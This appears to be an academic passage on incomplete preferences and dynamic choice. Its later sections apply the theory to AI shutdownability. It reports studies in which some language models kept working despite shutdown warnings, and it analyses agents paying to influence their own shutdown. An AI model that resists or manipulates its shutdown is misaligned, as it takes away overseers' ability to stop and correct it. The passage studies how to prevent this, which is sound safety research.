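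The Caprice Rule, the Conservative Approach and Dynamic Strong Maximality let the agent keep her preferential gaps, but they make her permissible choices depend on her past ones. Suppose two students with the same preferences must each choose between A and B−. The first has already refused B, and the second never had the chance to take it. Only the second may now take B−. Gustafsson thinks this difference is arbitrary, since the students' remaining options are identical. Defenders of gaps can reply that the students' histories differ, and that taking B− would complete a sequence of choices that the first student had reason to avoid from the start.

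This seems a smaller drawback than adopting an arbitrary exchange rate, since the rules restrict the student only when her preferences leave the choice open. It is still a drawback for agents who forget their past options or cannot foresee later ones, and a fixed ranking has a practical advantage for them. But that advantage depends on the agent's memory and circumstances, whereas Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires of every agent.

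## Pursuing goals without a single objective

The Caprice Rule and Dynamic Strong Maximality protect an agent with preference gaps from exploitation by making her take account of options she had earlier. An agent who pursues several goals over time also has to take account of her earlier options, even if nobody is trying to exploit her.

### Planning with several scores

Suppose the student has two years before she settles on a career. Each year she chooses one activity, and her gains in income and writing add up over the two years.

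| Year | Options, with gains in (income, writing) |
|---|---|
| first | paid research (2, 0); poetry workshop (0, 1) |
| second | legal traineeship (3, 0); part-time editing (1, 1); writing fellowship (0, 3) |

No option dominates another within a year, meaning that none scores at least as high as another on both goals and higher on one. Maximality therefore permits every option if she considers one year at a time. She may take the workshop and then the editing job, for a total of (1, 2), even though research followed by the fellowship would have given her (2, 3), which is higher on both goals.

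Dynamic programming avoids such mistakes by working backwards from the last stage. With one score, the agent records the best total she can still gain from each stage. With several scores there may be no best total, so she records every undominated one. This is vector-valued dynamic programming, since each total is a list of numbers, or vector. If g(s, a) is the gain from taking option a at stage s, and s′ is the stage it leads to, the set of totals for s is

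V(s) = the undominated members of {g(s, a) + v : a is available at s, v is in V(s′)}.

1. In the second year no option dominates another, so she keeps (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3).
2. She adds the gains from the first year. Research leads to (5, 0), (3, 1) or (2, 3), and the workshop leads to (3, 1), (1, 2) or (0, 4).
3. She discards (1, 2), which leaves (5, 0), (3, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 4).
4. She picks one of these four totals and takes the options that lead to it.

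Discarding dominated totals early is safe because adding the same gain to two totals doesn't change which is higher. But an option that is undominated in the second year can still produce a dominated total, as editing does after the workshop, so the student must also remember what she did in the first year. She may take the editing job if she spent that year on research, but not if she went to the workshop. Gustafsson's separability principle forbids this difference, because the total that dominates the workshop followed by editing, (2, 3), is out of reach once she has gone to the workshop. An agent who maximises a weighted sum doesn't need to remember her past choices, since the gains from them add the same amount to every remaining option.

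No weighting makes (3, 1) the best option. With a weight of w on income, (3, 1) scores 1 + 2w, (5, 0) scores 5w and (2, 3) scores 3 − w. So (3, 1) does at least as well as (5, 0) only if w is at most 1/3, and at least as well as (2, 3) only if w is at least 2/3. Solving the problem for every possible weighting would therefore find the other three totals but miss (3, 1). This matters only if the student cannot randomise. If she can, she prefers a fair coin toss between the plans for (5, 0) and (2, 3), which has expected scores of (3.5, 1.5), to (3, 1).

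Keeping every undominated total can take a lot of computation. Suppose she receives one point in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and so on, and can take each year's points as either income or writing. Every sequence of choices leads to a different undominated total, so there are 1,024 after ten years. The set is smaller when the scores are coarse. If each year's gains are whole numbers from 0 to 10, her income over ten years has at most 101 possible values, with at most one undominated total for each. Chance adds more computation because a plan needs a continuation for each possible outcome. With three possible outcomes and four undominated continuations for each, she must compare 64 combinations.

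### How guidance weakens as the set grows

The student can reduce the number of undominated totals by limiting the exchange rates she considers. In the following table, she prefers one total to another if the first scores at least as high at every weight in the range and higher at some weight.

| Weight on income | Totals that remain |
|---|---|
| 45% | (2, 3) |
| anywhere from 40% to 60% | (5, 0), (2, 3) |
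| anywhere from 0% to 100% | (5, 0), (3, 1), (2, 3), (0, 4) |

Each wider range adds utility functions to her set and so removes some of her preferences. Adding goals has the same effect. As an idealised case, suppose that 100 options have random scores for m unrelated goals. One option beats another on all m scores with probability 1/2ᵐ, so the agent ranks a given pair with probability 2/2ᵐ.

| Number of unrelated scores | Chance that she ranks a given pair | Average number of undominated options |
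|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | about 5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | about 14 |
| 5 | 1/16 | about 44 |
| 10 | 1/512 | more than 90 |

Adding utility functions weakens the agent's guidance more slowly if the scores tend to agree, and adding an average of existing functions does not weaken it at all. The worst addition is the reverse of a function already in the set, because the agent can then rank two options only if they have equal scores on that function. An agent with two unrelated scores can be quite purposeful, since she rejects about 95 of 100 options, but with ten unrelated scores she may choose almost any of them.

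### Weighted sums and hard choices in AI systems

Engineers who build AI systems with several goals usually combine the goals using fixed weights. In an example from Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2026), a self-driving car selects its path by minimising a single cost function that combines safety, comfort, progress and other objectives. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgement. The main alternative is Pareto optimisation, which discards dominated options without ranking the rest. In a study of liver transplants that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distances. They discarded the dominated policies and left the choice among the others to policymakers.

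Wang argues that neither weighted sums nor Pareto optimisation can identify a preference gap. A weighted sum ranks every pair of options. Pareto optimisation leaves a pair unranked whenever neither option dominates the other, regardless of how the agent compares them. For example, it does not rank three apples and four oranges against one apple and seven oranges, whether a shopper is indifferent between the bundles, has a preference gap or clearly prefers the first. Wang concludes that agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise hard choices, and explores combining several models in an ensemble as a remedy.

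This conclusion is too strong, because an agent can optimise with a limited range of weights. Suppose the weight on the first score ranges from 40% to 60%. A job that scores (9, 9) does not dominate corporate law, which scores (10, 0), but it is better at every weight in the range, so the agent prefers it. Corporate law and poetry, which scores (0, 10), are each better at some weights, so the agent has a preferential gap between them. If two options had equal scores at every weight, the agent would be indifferent. The difficulty is finding a range that matches what people care about.

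Data from forced choices can hide the range of a person's utility functions, because a system that assumes complete preferences treats people as irrational when they pick at random between answers they cannot compare. This mistake can affect whether the system leaves decisions to them, as well as its estimate of their values. In the models that Benavoli and colleagues build on, a robot has less reason to do so if it is too certain of what a person wants and regards her as irrational.

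Wang also discusses what an agent should do once it has identified a hard choice. People can sometimes form a preference by deliberating, without learning new facts. An AI agent would have to modify its own objectives to do this, and Wang thinks the benefits and drawbacks of allowing that are unclear. Picking arbitrarily is acceptable when choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but it seems unfitting for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother.

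### A committee with vetoes

An agent with incomplete preferences may have an incentive to complete them. The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell describe such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over any change. They argue that the subagents can all gain by agreeing in advance to randomise, and that this agreement makes the agent's preferences complete.

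Suppose the student works in journalism, which scores (4, 4) for income and writing, and will change jobs only if two advisers both agree. One adviser cares only about her income and the other only about her writing. Next year she will receive one offer, with an 80% chance of corporate law, which scores (10, 0), and a 20% chance of poetry, which scores (0, 10). The writing adviser would veto law and the income adviser would veto poetry, so she would stay in journalism either way.

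The advisers can do better by agreeing now that she will accept poetry if it comes, and accept law with probability one quarter. She then has a 20% chance of each new job and a 60% chance of staying, so her expected scores are (4.4, 4.4). The agreement also fits a complete ranking. With a 40% weight on income, poetry scores 6, while journalism and law both score 4, so a student with this weighting would always accept poetry and could choose at random whether to accept law. By the scalarisation theorem, if she can randomise over her plans, every plan that no other plan beats on both scores is best at some fixed weighting.

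The argument has three weak points. First, the agreement has to be binding. If law arrives and the random draw favours it, the writing adviser will want to use the veto. Second, the student must value gambles by their expected scores. Someone who accepts negative dominance will not prefer the agreement to journalism, because the agreement cannot lead to a job she prefers to journalism. Third, an agent with gaps need not consist of advisers who can each veto a plan that leaves them worse off. Without vetoes, the student could also plan to accept law and refuse poetry, which has expected scores of (8.8, 0.8). This plan is also undominated, but it fits a weight on income of 60% or more instead of 40%. The argument therefore gives her a reason to follow a plan that fits some exchange rate, but her preferences do not determine which one.

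Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell with small decision trees in which an agent avoids dominated plans without completing its preferences. In the simple money pump, the student must avoid ending with A− but may choose either A or B. Wentworth answered that small trees implicitly assign zero probability to most possible trades, and that a larger world offers more opportunities to bargain. Petersen's guarantees for Dynamic Strong Maximality do not depend on the size of the tree, so a larger world does not by itself force an agent with gaps into dominated plans. But his rule compares whole plans, and the advisers' bargain is better on both scores than staying in journalism whatever happens, so the student may not refuse the bargain for that plan. She may still choose among the undominated plans.

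### Trammelling

Petersen also asks whether his rule gradually completes an agent's preferences. He calls this trammelling, which he says occurs when repeated choices shrink the set of options that the agent may choose.

Petersen argues, conceptually rather than by proving a theorem, that trammelling cannot occur if the agent knows which choices and chance events may lie ahead. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but only because it has already chosen arbitrarily. Similarly, any plan the student may adopt at the start remains permissible while she carries it out, and she loses only options she had reason to exclude from the beginning.

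Petersen proves formal results for agents who meet options they had not considered, assuming that no chance events occur. If the decision tree grows but contains no new outcomes, the agent may still choose any outcome that was permissible before. New outcomes can restrict this choice. Suppose the student chooses B over A, believing the choice to be final, and the recruiter then unexpectedly offers her A−. She has no preference between B and A−, but she could have had A, which is better than A−. His extended rule therefore requires her to keep B.

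He also proves that this has a limit. Suppose the outcomes divide into classes, and the agent ranks any two outcomes in the same class but never two from different classes. If her preferences are transitive, she always remains free to choose among the best outcomes of the different classes. With three classes, she can choose among at least three outcomes, no matter how many choices she faces.

The student's preferences do not divide in this way. She ranks unemployment below both law and poetry, so it would have to be in the same class as each of them, but she does not rank law against poetry. Any outcome that is worse than both of two unranked outcomes, or better than both, causes the same problem. Without the classes, Petersen proves only that she can still choose freely among unranked outcomes if there is no outcome she strictly prefers to any of them. This covers far fewer choices, since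 she can usually imagine a slightly better job. His limit is more useful for an agent that does have separate classes of outcomes, as in Thornley's proposal for AI systems.

### One run and many runs

A single choice from one menu always fits some complete ranking, so only choices from several menus can reveal that preferences are incomplete, as the failure of beta showed. The same applies to whole plans. Under the advisers' agreement, everything the student does fits a 40% weight on income, but if she faced the same prospects again, she could choose a plan that fits a different weight.

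Wentworth objects that the freedom to choose among several permissible plans has little practical use. Once an agent has settled on a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete, and people affected by a powerful machine care about what it does, not which other plans it could have adopted. Petersen replies that if several plans are permissible, the agent has no reason to shift probability from one to another.

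Each point is right about a different situation. A person lives only once, and if she treats her whole life as a single decision problem, she never gets a fresh start in which her choices could reveal her preferential gaps. Developers, however, can run an AI system many times from the same state and compare its choices. Even if those choices vary, the system could still protect its plan against interference in each run. Petersen agrees that having several permissible plans is not enough to make an agent accept shutdown.

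### Gaps and the shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what would happen if the button stayed unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it. Theorems of this kind assume that the agent's preferences are complete, and Thornley proposes to avoid their conclusions by training agents to have gaps in their preferences.

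The proposal concerns trajectories, the complete courses of an agent's operation up to shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state the target condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, under which the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but never between trajectories of different lengths. Suppose it can write a report that scores 6 or 7 in a short run, and 8 or 10 in a long one. It prefers 7 to 6 and 10 to 8, but does not rank any short run against any long run. Indifference would not work, because an agent indifferent between the short run scoring 7 and both long runs would, by transitivity, be indifferent between the long runs too, despite preferring 10 to 8.

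Cullen and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers trajectory X to trajectory Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. An indifferent agent also lacks a preference on this definition, so the evidence of a preferential gap rather than indifference is that the agent still chooses at random when one of the trajectories improves.

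Thornley proves that the condition, together with others, implies Neutrality, which is roughly that the agent never accepts a loss to change the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. In one test prompt from a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, for example, an agent drafting a speech can give up one point of quality to make a longer run more likely.

| | Chance of a short run | Score if short | Chance of a long run | Score if long | Expected score |
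|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 60% | 4 | 40% | 9 | 6.0 |
| pay | 30% | 3 | 70% | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score pays, but a neutral agent does nothing, because paying lowers its score whichever length occurs. In a stronger version, the agent adds up its expected scores given each possible length and takes the option with the higher sum, here 13 instead of 11. For lotteries that cover the same lengths, this agent still maximises a single number, which ignores how likely each length is.

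The committee argument applies here too. Suppose the agent will receive one of two tasks, with equal probability, and can again give up one point to influence its shutdown.

| Task | Do nothing | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| better in a long run | 50% long; scores 10 if long, 1 if short | 90% long; scores 9 if long, 0 if short |
| better in a short run | 50% long; scores 1 if long, 10 if short | 10% long; scores 0 if long, 9 if short |

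Once the agent knows its task, Neutrality requires it to do nothing. But suppose it chooses a plan before it knows. If it plans to do nothing, its average score is 5.5 in both long and short runs. If it plans to pay in both tasks, nine out of ten long runs come from the first task and score 9, and the rest score 0, so the average is 8.1. The average in short runs is also 8.1. Neutrality applied to plans therefore requires the agent to pay, which is the same kind of bargain that the student's advisers made. Neutrality also violates independence, because the agent prefers doing nothing to paying in each task, but prefers the mixture of tasks in which it pays to the mixture in which it does nothing.

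Comparing whole plans protects an agent with incomplete preferences from money pumps, but here it also gives the agent a reason to influence its own shutdown. Unless a further condition rules out plans that do this, the proposal works only for agents that decide after learning which task they have.

### Training tests

Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delays shutdown. The training method rewards an agent less for choosing a trajectory length that it has already chosen often. In a series of runs through the same world, the reward for a coin of value c in run i is

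λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where a is the number of earlier runs with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose that λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in its first two runs. In the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 for another short run and about 1.11 for a long one. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally valuable before the multiplier applies.

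The agent cannot remember its earlier runs, so it cannot alternate between lengths. The policies that maximise its expected reward choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible whichever they choose. The agent's lack of preference within one run comes from training it to maximise a single quantity over a series of runs.

Cullen and colleagues extended the tests to neural networks and language models, using a λ of 0.9 and series of 32 runs. The later version reports that, in grid worlds not seen in training, these networks collected about 74% of the coins available for the length they chose. Networks with ordinary training collected 64% to 67% and always chose the same length in a given world.

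The later version also reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training prompt described a task and offered a better and a worse result for both a short and a long run. On new tasks, the average probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5% to 48.7% for Qwen and from 78.9% to 50.2% for Llama. Both models almost always chose the better result for the length they picked.

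A harder test used 500 prompts like the one about the speech, which, unlike the training prompts, involve probabilities. In every prompt, paying raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| share of prompts on which paying is the likelier choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

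The training therefore changed behaviour on a kind of choice it did not include, and the fall below one half suggests that the models did not just become more random. But Neutrality requires an agent never to pay, and Qwen still assigned an average probability of 30% to paying. The prompts were also short descriptions with labelled answers, so the results provide little evidence about agents that must discover how to influence their shutdown.

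### Is the cost worth paying?

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley's theorem does not show that dangerous agents would resist a request to shut down, because the theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog that prefers to eat something unpleasant may still prefer to drop it when its owner tells it to. A request is also evidence of danger, since people are more likely to shut an agent down if its actions threaten a catastrophe, so an agent that cares about human preferences may want to comply. It may also care whether it disobeyed, although Thornley assumes that agents are indifferent between histories that differ only in attempts to manipulate the shutdown button.

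Thorstad thinks the experimental evidence of resistance to shutdown is limited too. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models kept working on maths problems in 88% to 95% of runs after a warning that the next step would shut them down. An instruction to comply cut this to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4. In another study, resistance disappeared when the researchers told models how to let the shutdown happen. This evidence weakens the claim that resistance is hard to prevent in general. But Thorstad's argument about requests assumes that the agent already gives human preferences considerable weight, and Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that may not.

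Thorstad's other objection is that neutral agents perform worse. If pressing a button in a grid world gives an agent longer to collect coins, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many more coins it could collect. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of a tax evader who notes that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he doesn't pay. The evader ignores his influence on whether he goes to jail, just as the neutral agent ignores its influence on how long it runs.

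Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness departs from the ordinary one, which would reward an agent for extending its run. Part of the loss in ordinary usefulness is avoidable. The later version of their paper suggests training agents to randomise only where they can choose the length of their run directly, in the hope that in deployment, where shutdown happens by chance, they will work normally but give nothing up to change the chance of shutdown. People can then decide whether a task deserves more time. Some value is still lost when the agent would have judged this better than people do, and Thorstad is right that this loss has no upper limit.

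Benavoli and colleagues propose a solution that does not depend on gaps between short and long runs. They make the agent's preference about shutdown depend on what the person has asked for, and give obeying that instruction absolute priority over the task, so no gain on the task can compensate for evading a requested shutdown. Such preferences violate continuity, like those of the person who accepts no chance of death for a second candy bar. The agent can rank all its options, and it has a reason to comply instead of merely lacking a reason to resist. But if the priority also applies to probabilities, the agent must give up any amount of useful work for the slightest reduction in the risk of disobeying. A neutral agent avoids this problem because it will not sacrifice any of its work to make shutdown more or less likely.
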